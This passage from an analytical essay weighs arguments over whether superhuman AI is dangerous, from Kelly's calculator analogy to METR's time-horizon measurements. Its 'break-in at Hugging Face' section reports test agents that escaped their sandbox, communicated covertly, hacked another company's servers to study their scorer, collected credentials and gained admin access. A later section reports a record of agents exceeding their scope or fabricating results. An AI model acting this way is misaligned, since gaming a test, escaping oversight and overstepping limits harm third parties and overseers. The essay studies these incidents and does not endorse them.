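These cases therefore add only a little support to the fear of a takeover. Trading accidents were likely whether or not general superhuman AI would be dangerous. Suppose they had a 95% chance of happening if it would be dangerous and a 90% chance if it wouldn't. Someone who started with a 10% chance of danger would raise it to about 10.5%. The accidents do support a few of the smaller claims in Wiener's and Russell's arguments, such as that machines carry out bad instructions faster than people can correct them, but they aren't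 examples of a machine that models the people around it and plans to get past them.

A sceptic can also point out that ordinary safety measures contained most of the damage. Pinker, whom Russell quotes, expects the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to deal with the serious risks of AI, and people who regard AI as a normal technology hold a similar view. The trading cases give this some support. In 2010, the market began to recover just after a five-second pause in trading, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more such pauses rather than taxes or limits on fast trading. At Knight, a second technician with a checklist might have prevented the failure.

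Russell replies that the same advanced societies produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. He adds that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out how things could fail, which is what he thinks he is doing. His second point seems logically right to me, because Pinker can't rely on that culture and also ask its members to keep quiet about AI.

Knight is an awkward example for both sides. In November 2010 the SEC had adopted a rule requiring controls on automated trading, and Knight's own staff had concluded that the company complied with it. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million through a different mistake and fixed only that problem. Ordinary safety measures were in place, but they failed. However, the failure ruined no one outside the company, and regulators could study it afterwards and make Knight hire a consultant to review its controls.

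People can learn from accidents like this if they survive the first one and the machine doesn't work against the remedy. Both conditions held for the trading programs. The pause in Chicago worked partly because the programs it interrupted weren't trying to get around it. After the incidents involving AI agents in 2026, people can't assume the same of more general systems.

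## If every machine is better than us at something, does "superhuman" mean anything?

Calling one system more general than another assumes that we can compare machines with very different abilities. Kevin Kelly doubts that we can say which of them is smarter. In his 2016 TED talk, *How AI Can Bring On a Second Industrial Revolution*, he said that people wrongly imagine intelligence as a single note that gets louder from a mouse to a chimpanzee to a genius. He thinks a mind is more like a symphony, with perhaps a hundred kinds of thinking playing at different volumes. A calculator is already "smarter than you are in arithmetic", a GPS device is smarter at navigation, and a search engine has a better long-term memory.

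Kelly's 2017 essay adds evidence from animals. If intelligence were one quantity, he argues, we could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, but nobody has evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, but it is dim in other respects. Machines are uneven too. He calls the calculator "a genius in math". Google's memory is far better than ours, he says, but people do so many other things better than Google that nobody calls it a superhuman AI. Because of this unevenness, he considers "smarter than humans" meaningless.

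Kelly also predicts that no machine will ever do everything better than people. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift us, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He expects the same of thinking, because engineers always face trade-offs, and a device built to do everything, like a Swiss army knife, does none of its jobs very well.

This prediction is hard to reconcile with Kelly's claim about meaning. A machine that did everything better than people would be smarter than people in a clear sense, and Kelly has to understand that sense to predict that nobody will build one. He also ends by saying that he could be wrong, that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is "greater than zero", and that engineers should make AI friendly. He can give a singularity a probability only if the idea means something. So his real position is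 probably that superhuman AI is unlikely, which is an engineering claim and much easier to test.

### Better at every part of the game

Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten replied to the essay in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, published by the university's CITP. He points out that superintelligence could exist even if everything Kelly says is true, since it would only have to outperform us, not resemble us or be unlimited.

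Felten's example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing, and hitting accurately and with power. Every major league centre fielder is far better than Felten at each of these skills, and so vastly better at the job. Intelligence may have many dimensions too, and one mind can still be more intelligent than another by being ahead in all of them.

Economists and mathematicians say that one thing dominates another if it is at least as good in every dimension and better in at least one. The invented scores below, out of 10, show why this definition avoids Kelly's objection.

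| | Arithmetic | Language | Planning | Average, equal weights | Average, 90% of the weight on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| Person | 2 | 8 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Imagined machine | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9.3 | 9.9 |

Whether the person or the calculator comes out ahead depends on how much weight we give arithmetic, and no fact about the world settles that, so Kelly is right about this pair. But the imagined machine comes out ahead of the person under any weights, so we can call it smarter without first agreeing on them.

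A commenter on Felten's post objected that we know what skills a centre fielder needs and can measure them, but we understand intelligence much less well. This is a good reason to be cautious about announcing that a machine has overtaken us in everything. But the idea of being overtaken still has meaning, just as weight would if our scales were bad.

Felten thinks that people and machines have each been ahead in some dimensions for years, and that this may continue for a while. If machine intelligence continues to have separate dimensions, machines will pass us in one after another, not all on a particular day. Kelly hopes that people will work alongside machines that think differently. He said in his talk that a team of a person and an AI was the best chess player in the world, better than either alone. Such a team needs the person to contribute something the machine lacks, and on Felten's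 view people would have less and less of that to contribute.

### The chimpanzee's memory

Russell's reply to Kelly doesn't depend on a machine being better at everything. Russell agrees that intelligence has many dimensions, and says that comparing the intelligence of AlphaGo and Google's search engine is "quite meaningless". But he argues that Kelly's reasoning would also mean people aren't smarter than chimpanzees, because chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees.

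Russell's evidence about memory comes from well-known research at Kyoto University. *A Circuit Model for Working Memory* describes the test that Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa developed. Numerals between 1 and 9 appear briefly at scattered positions on a touchscreen. White squares then cover them, and the participant must touch the squares in the numerical order of the hidden numerals. In results published in 2007, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu outperformed university students. When five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second, he was right about 80% of the time and the students about 40%.

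Critics objected that Ayumu had practised far more than the students had. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that people who practised the task reached his accuracy. Scores on such tests can also reflect difficulties other than memory. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, a later study with two-digit numerals, found that chimpanzees did worse with more numerals even when the numerals stayed visible. Russell's "probably" therefore looks too generous. The experiments show that a chimpanzee can be very good at this task, but they don't show that chimpanzees have better short-term memories than people with the same training.

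Russell's reply doesn't depend on this result. It needs only one kind of thinking in which a less powerful animal beats us, and Kelly's own example of squirrels remembering acorns provides one. Squirrels may be unbeatable at that, but the survival of the squirrels in a city park depends on the people who run it. Nobody in this debate believes that people are better than every other animal at every kind of thinking. If we were, Kelly could consistently say that we are smarter than all of them, and Russell would have no counterexample.

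Russell has shown that one species can control another even if we can't rank them on a single scale, but not that machines will ever be able to control us. Kelly could answer that people gained control through a particular combination of abilities, perhaps language and cooperation, and that machines might never have the right combination. That doubt is reasonable, but assessing it requires looking at what a given machine can do, and the squirrel's memory isn't evidence about that.

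### Is all intelligence specialised?

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, went further than Kelly in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He argued that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus and a person's in being human, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats random guessing when results are averaged over all possible problems.

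A small example shows why the theorem is true. Suppose someone has to predict the third flip of a coin after seeing two heads. If all eight possible sequences of three flips are equally likely, three heads is as likely as two heads followed by a tail, so any method of predicting the third flip will be right half the time. The same is true after a thousand heads in a row.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's answer, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), is that we don't live in a world like that. In the real world, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times will almost certainly do so again, and methods that can learn from such patterns do better than those that can't. He compares several methods of prediction:

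- A fixed rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is excellent for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others. If a coin has landed heads 7 times in 100, the rule still predicts 73%.
- Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias from the flips. After the same 100 flips, it gives heads a chance of 8/102, or about 8%.
- A person can also notice an order. If the flips go heads, tails, tails, four times over, Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of 5/14, or about 36%, on the next flip. A person sees the pattern and confidently expects heads.

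None of these methods works in every imaginable world, but each is more general than the one before it. The fixed rule resembles a calculator because it is as good as possible at one thing and can't learn anything else.

Yudkowsky says much the same about the octopus. People aren't perfectly general, but their intelligence works in places evolution never prepared it for, which is why they have walked on the Moon and no octopus could. He grants that the part of the brain that controls movement might never adapt to eight arms, but he expects that people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they have learned to fly aeroplanes.

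Chollet also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world, so a superhuman brain wouldn't either. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all very similar, and that by the same logic, the fact that the cleverest chimpanzees build no rockets would show that no human will ever reach the Moon. He added that no person could have reinvented Go alone and then beaten its greatest masters, but the program AlphaGo Zero did this in three days.

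This is a good reply to the claim that the best human performance sets a limit on machines. Yudkowsky is less convincing when he says he sees no strong reason why a general system couldn't overtake human reasoning and science in a similar way. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, with a certain result each time, while a scientist often has to wait for an experiment. Kelly argues that even physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about particle physics without a collider. Yudkowsky accepts that there may be a counterargument, and says only that no theorem rules out such a system.

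Chollet still compares minds. Later, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described intelligence as the ability to adapt to things you haven't prepared for, rather than reciting what you've seen before. One system can have more of this ability than another, and a calculator has none.

### Superhuman without being general

The same dispute returned in December 2025, when Yann LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was nonsense and that people only seem general to themselves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said a human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun had cited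 chess as something people are terrible at, but Hassabis found it more impressive that people had invented the game.

Two months later, LeCun and his co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). The paper argues that people have limited time and memory, so they can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Even Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human chess player, is good at chess only compared with other people.

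They go on to propose a goal for the whole field, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at any task people can do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. This is at least as ambitious as what most people mean by general AI. LeCun seems to have been consistent on this, since a commenter in the forum discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes him as denying that general intelligence exists while accepting that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". Someone who worries about superhuman AI could therefore drop the word "general" and be just as worried.

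Goldfeder and colleagues defend Kelly's trade-off. They argue that, with limited resources, a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry will lose to a specialist at either job. That is plausible when the systems have similar resources, but it only compares machines with each other. A general system could be worse than the best protein program and still be far better than every biologist. They also allow that a broad system might match the specialists by sending each task to a specialised part of itself, in which case anyone dealing with it from outside would find it good at both jobs.

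*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Kelly, argues that trade-offs may also constrain brains more than machines. Matsuzawa has suggested that as our ancestors acquired language, they lost some of the memory that chimpanzees still have, because a brain has limited room. If he is right, this is an example of Kelly's trade-off. But a company that runs short of computing power can buy more, whereas a skull can't grow to fit both abilities.

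### Measuring skill and breadth separately

The simplest way to make "superhuman" unambiguous is to measure separately how well a system does a task and how many kinds of task it can do. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, does this. It classes calculator software as narrow and not AI, chess programs such as Stockfish as narrow but superhuman AI, and ChatGPT as general but only "emerging", the lowest level of performance it gives to any AI. Separating the two measures shows that the calculator argument jumps from narrow systems to general ones.

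Later definitions use different measures, but none of them puts a calculator anywhere near superhuman AI.

| Definition | What it measures | How a calculator does |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Versatility and proficiency, compared with a well-educated adult | Proficient at one thing, with no versatility |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | How fast a system learns new and useful tasks | Can't learn |
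| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | The range of goals it can achieve, and of environments it can achieve them in | One kind of goal |

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the most careful case against ranking minds on a single scale. They argue that there are countless possible goals and environments, and that any way of listing and weighting them is arbitrary. This makes it hard to measure a machine's breadth as well as its skill. Suppose a machine beats people in eight domains out of ten, and the two exceptions are manual work and looking after children. If someone divides each exception into ten smaller domains, such as folding laundry and tying shoelaces, the same machine now beats people in 8 domains out of 28, or 29% instead of 80%. A phrase like "virtually all domains" in Bostrom's definition therefore can't have a precise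 meaning.

Some systems are still clearly narrower than others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say there is no sharp break between narrow and general systems, but they agree that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". A calculator is narrower still. A vague boundary can have clear cases on both sides, as the boundary between hills and mountains does.

They expect future AI to remain strange, with superhuman ability in some areas and surprising incompetence in others, which they consider much more likely than a machine that outperforms us at nearly everything. They warn critics against concluding from one ridiculous mistake that a system lacks general intelligence. An image program may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, but people also make odd mistakes when they see optical illusions. They also warn enthusiasts against inferring general intelligence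 from a high score on an IQ test.

If they are right, the threshold in Bostrom's definition may matter less than it seems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a passage in which he mentions calculators and says that the profound issues arise only with machines that have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board". But a machine that was bad at laundry could still be very hard to control if it were far better than people at hacking, persuasion and strategy. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work they build on, warns that people who don't expect superintelligence until AI becomes like us might be caught off guard. Whether Kelly's uneven minds are safer therefore depends on what they are good at.

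### Who is better at multiplication?

For a while, language models were bad at arithmetic. A cheap pocket calculator can multiply any two three-digit numbers correctly, but Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, got only 59% of these problems right.

Language models struggle with long calculations partly because they produce answers in small pieces, and one wrong piece can spoil everything after it. Multiplying two five-digit numbers on paper takes 25 single-digit multiplications plus carrying and adding, or roughly 50 steps in all. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting them all right is 0.99 to the power 50, or about 61%. At 99.9% a step, the chance rises to about 95%. Goldfeder and colleagues criticize language models generally because errors build up as the output gets longer. The calculation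 underestimates the chance of success for a model that checks its work, because it counts every mistake as a failure, even one the model would have corrected.

A model with access to a calculator can avoid nearly all of this. It writes a request containing the two numbers and the operation, other software does the multiplication, and the result is added to the text the model is working from. The model still has to call the calculator when it needs to multiply, and it has to copy the numbers correctly. By 2026 developers routinely connect models to calculators and other programs, so a model's score at mental arithmetic is a poor measure of what the whole system can do. Papers may also continue to describe old weaknesses after the models have changed. In February 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel mentioned that language models struggle with counting, but they were discussing Schneider's account,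 and one of her examples is Llama 2, which dates from 2023.

People have used calculators for decades to make up for their own weaknesses. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post sceptical of the whole concept, nevertheless says that people with computers are closer to being general intelligences than people without them. A person or a language model can use a calculator for arithmetic, but a calculator can't draw on anyone's skill with language, because it can't ask for help or use the answer.

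In 2023, GPT-4 was worse at multiplication than a calculator that costs a few dollars, but it was much more capable overall. It could explain what multiplication is for, write a program to do it, and draft a letter about the result. Developers can connect a model to a calculator, and in the same way they can let it email strangers or place orders on a stock exchange.

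## Are the AI systems of 2026 more like calculators or like general agents?

The leading AI systems of 2026 are much more like general agents than calculators. A calculator is harmless because it lacks breadth, objectives pursued over time, a model of the world and of people, means of acting, and the ability to learn or get help. The leading AI systems have all five of these features to some degree.

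Any of these systems can still answer one question at a time as a chatbot, but developers also give them tools and leave them to work. Each day in October 2026, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 working days for each researcher at OpenAI, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Anyone who uses a model this way has already given it an objective and some means of acting. It's harder to say how far such an agent can get on its own and what it will do when it gets stuck.

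### How long a task can they finish?

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures agents by their time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task that an agent is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 12 hours. Agents are usually much faster than people on the tasks they complete.

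METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and times them. It then runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The table's figures come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, except for the last, which comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

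| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | Roughly 16 hours |

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and the best models now complete some of its hardest tasks. Lee notes that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66. The results also depend increasingly on how METR analyses them. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

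Half the time is also a low standard, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, says that reliability has always been the main problem with this kind of AI, and that a graph of 50% success doesn't address it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at 4 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. A simple curve fits both figures. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the 50% horizon is *h* hours:

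chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + t/h)

For a 4-hour task and a 16-hour horizon, this is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%. The same curve reaches 95% only for tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% for tasks of about 10 minutes. Those last two figures are rough extrapolations, since METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure a 99% horizon accurately.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that software scores all of them and that none involves dealing with other agents. Naam, a technology writer, compares the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that agents handle research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Horizons extrapolated from the benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.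 METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster, which accounts for part of the gap but leaves much of it unexplained.

### Are they broad as well as persistent?

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a long time horizon is better evidence of persistence than of breadth. METR has found similar growth in other domains, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A model that can finish a programming task that takes a person a day may fail at a different kind of task that takes a person a few minutes.

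The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates both how hard each test is and how capable each model is, which allows comparison of models that took different tests. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

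Naam's rule of thumb is that a five-point gain on the index has gone with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, that is 2.8 doublings a year, or one about every four months. He distrusts forecasts made this way, and the gap he found at Google and OpenAI is a good reason to distrust them. A single score also hides uneven ability, because a model can gain points by improving at what it already does well.

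A calculator would score zero on nearly every test in this index, so placing it there would not be useful. The 2026 systems have broad but uneven abilities, much as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expected.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, wrote the METR report. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment.

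The agents were taking a security test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release and ran without the safeguards it applies to public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

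Some agents that were stuck on their tasks found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the published description of the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn more about this scorer. They ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

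OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check. The agents already had answers that the test would have accepted, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

These models write out their reasoning, and claims about what the agents believed or intended are based on that text. It shows a fairly detailed model of the world with a serious mistake. Russell's imaginary AlphaGo++ had to infer from a board game what determined its reward, but the agents at OpenAI could read a paper about how their test worked. The agents then looked for ways to tamper with the result, as the models in Palisade's chess study did.

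They also got a lot of help from one another. One agent, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with that agent. Others persuaded agents with little budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might teach the group something.

This only partly fits the theory of instrumental goals. OpenAI says some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group, roughly as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But an agent that pursued only its own score would be unlikely to ruin its own run to help other agents. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training models to work in teams, which would be a more ordinary explanation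 for some of this behaviour.

METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. A few refused. Some wrote that they wouldn't help with something clearly unethical, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Early reports had made the episode sound more innocent. Fortune (2026) said that the AI didn't know it was hacking. It also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he may be right about the lack of malice.

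The attack also shows why low reliability is only partly reassuring. An attacker may need to succeed only once, while an employer needs a worker who succeeds nearly every time. If 700 agents each had an independent 1% chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. The real agents weren't independent, because they shared what they found. Sharing could leave them all stuck on the same bad idea, but it also made one agent's discovery quickly available to hundreds of others.

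### Was it a bid for control?

Neither account suggests that the agents wanted lasting control of anything; they were trying to pass a test. In the cases METR examined, when agents reasoned about altering the records of their own actions, the aim was to fool the automatic scorer, never people. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators METR had identified.

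METR's evidence has limits, though. Its investigation stopped at 13 July, and over the following six days agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own computers. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of those six days. METR also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The incident happened under unusually bad conditions. OpenAI later built a test of how often its model would compromise computer systems during ExploitGym, and the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it already used elsewhere would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible because it had given persistent agents impossible tasks without its usual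 protections.

In early July, before anyone had understood what the agents were doing, OpenAI's security team repaired the affected service, which wiped an earlier message board. Agents had a new one running on 8 July, the day the repaired service came back. They were probably newly started agents that rediscovered the idea, so this isn't evidence that any agent defended itself. But unlike the trading programs in the Flash Crash, these agents were looking for a way around anything that kept them from a passing score.

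Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writes in a personal essay that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to "full-blown AI takeover". She agrees that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to plan far ahead. But she fears that slightly more capable agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and bring later models into it, and she thinks agents will probably be able to start one within six months. "Halfway" is hard to assess because there's no agreed scale. Cotra had read the transcripts, though, and she lists five things she had got wrong before reading them, including how many agents were involved and what they were trying to do.

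The earlier example of updating on a year of general agents assumed that a serious incident had only a 5% chance of happening if superhuman AI wouldn't be dangerous. That is far too low for agents given impossible tasks and few safeguards. Suppose instead that the chance was 90% if general superhuman AI would be dangerous and 60% if it wouldn't. Someone who started with a 10% chance of danger should then move to about 14%, compared with 52.6% in the earlier example. These numbers are also invented. They support a modest change of mind, but a sceptic can't count 2026 as a quiet year.

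### Is Hugging Face an isolated case?

METR has a record of 44 cases in which agents from the big developers did things their users didn't want, got out of a test environment or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These cases show that the problem isn't limited to a single freak event, but we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many times agents ran without trouble.

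In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. At least 103 of those runs, or 84%, contained none. That is still a high rate of actions that nobody asked for, but evaluators design such tests to provoke trouble, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This supports ordinary safety measures, since the company found the problem and acted on it before the public had the model. It also means OpenAI still hadn't reliably solved the problem two months after the Hugging Face incident. Infobae reports that OpenAI released a successor,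 GPT-6.2 Astra, on 18 November, but the release alone doesn't show that the company fixed the problem.

None of these cases was a bid for lasting control. The Hugging Face case and the British runs were both tests, and OpenAI's agents were running with reduced safeguards. But staying within an authorised scope is a problem only for a machine that can choose actions outside it, so nobody tests calculators for this.

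### Research that the agents couldn't do

The same kinds of agent can be surprisingly poor at open-ended work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and computers for experiments to produce a publishable paper. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agents' version.

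The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One called the experiments and methodological choices "bizarre".

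Most of the failures were errors of judgment. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small tests, and left more than half of their credit unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human experts later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

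The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months answering the same question in their own way. A second attempt at one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the result probably doesn't depend on one model. Newer models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

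Kirgis's research agents and OpenAI's agents were both bad at judging when to stop. Kirgis's agents gave up on good ideas too early, while OpenAI's kept attacking Hugging Face long after they had answers that would have passed. The research agents were also honest in a way OpenAI's weren't. Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or misrepresented results and found none, and the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. So an agent that fails at a hard task won't necessarily cheat. Much seems to depend on the model's training and what the task rewards.

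OpenAI's records of its own research are less discouraging than the Kirgis study, but they also show people doing much of the work. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to Help Net Security's report on the announcement, agents needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

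A November update, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), gives success rates for agents working alone. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which would affect the trend. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run models. Even so, in an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

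### Are the systems helping to improve themselves?

Unlike calculators, the AI systems of 2026 contributed to the design of their successors, though how much is in dispute. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a METR report on Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably came from using AI in the research. Mowshowitz, who was already worried, takes this to mean that AI may be less than a year from driving its own improvement.

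Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed some of the most useful evidence from the published report. Naam calls that irresponsible. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

A smaller METR study found more modest results for AI agents. It used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared what people and AI agents would each have to spend for the same improvement. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models each had up to $10,000, and the best two gained about 1% and 1.5%. At least on this task, agents were competitive with people on a small budget but fell behind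 on a larger one.

These systems can get help and can help build better systems, but people still choose the direction. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind its latest models, though some said that ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra had come out of conversations with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

### Newport's case against superintelligence

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, accepts that AI agents can do harm but denies that they are on the way to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He dismisses the hope that models will get there by improving themselves, calling it an old science-fiction idea that lets people avoid the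 technical details. He also points out that many of the most impressive AI systems, including those that predict protein structures and drive cars, have little to do with language models.

He may well be right that important ideas are missing, and the rejected papers in the Kirgis study fit that view. But his essay doesn't name those ideas, so it is hard to tell what progress towards them would look like. One reader replied that the leading models had scored below 2% early in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve, and had completely solved it by September. That overstates the result, because the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% only with extra features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. Even 62.7% is an enormous rise in half a year, and anyone who thinks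 that present methods are close to their limit has to explain it. But a high score on puzzles doesn't show that a model can run a research project.

Newport blames the Hugging Face attack on negligence. He says OpenAI took a fairly common technology that millions of programmers use with few problems, added dangerous features and removed restrictions. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway. He expects more "cyber mayhem" from the AI companies in the near future, but no catastrophe, and he thinks responsible testing would prevent the mayhem.

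OpenAI admits in its own account that it left out safeguards and missed early warnings, which supports much of this explanation. But the explanation doesn't put the agents in the same class as calculators, because no amount of negligence with a calculator could have led to an attack on another company. Newport's argument is about how far the technology can go and who is to blame when it does harm, so someone could accept all of it and still reject the comparison with calculators.

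## Is there a better argument for reassurance behind the weak one?

The failure of the calculator argument doesn't show that superhuman AI is dangerous, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Other sceptics have supplied the kind of premise that the calculator argument lacks, mostly without mentioning calculators, and some of their arguments are much harder to dismiss.

### Machines that only advise

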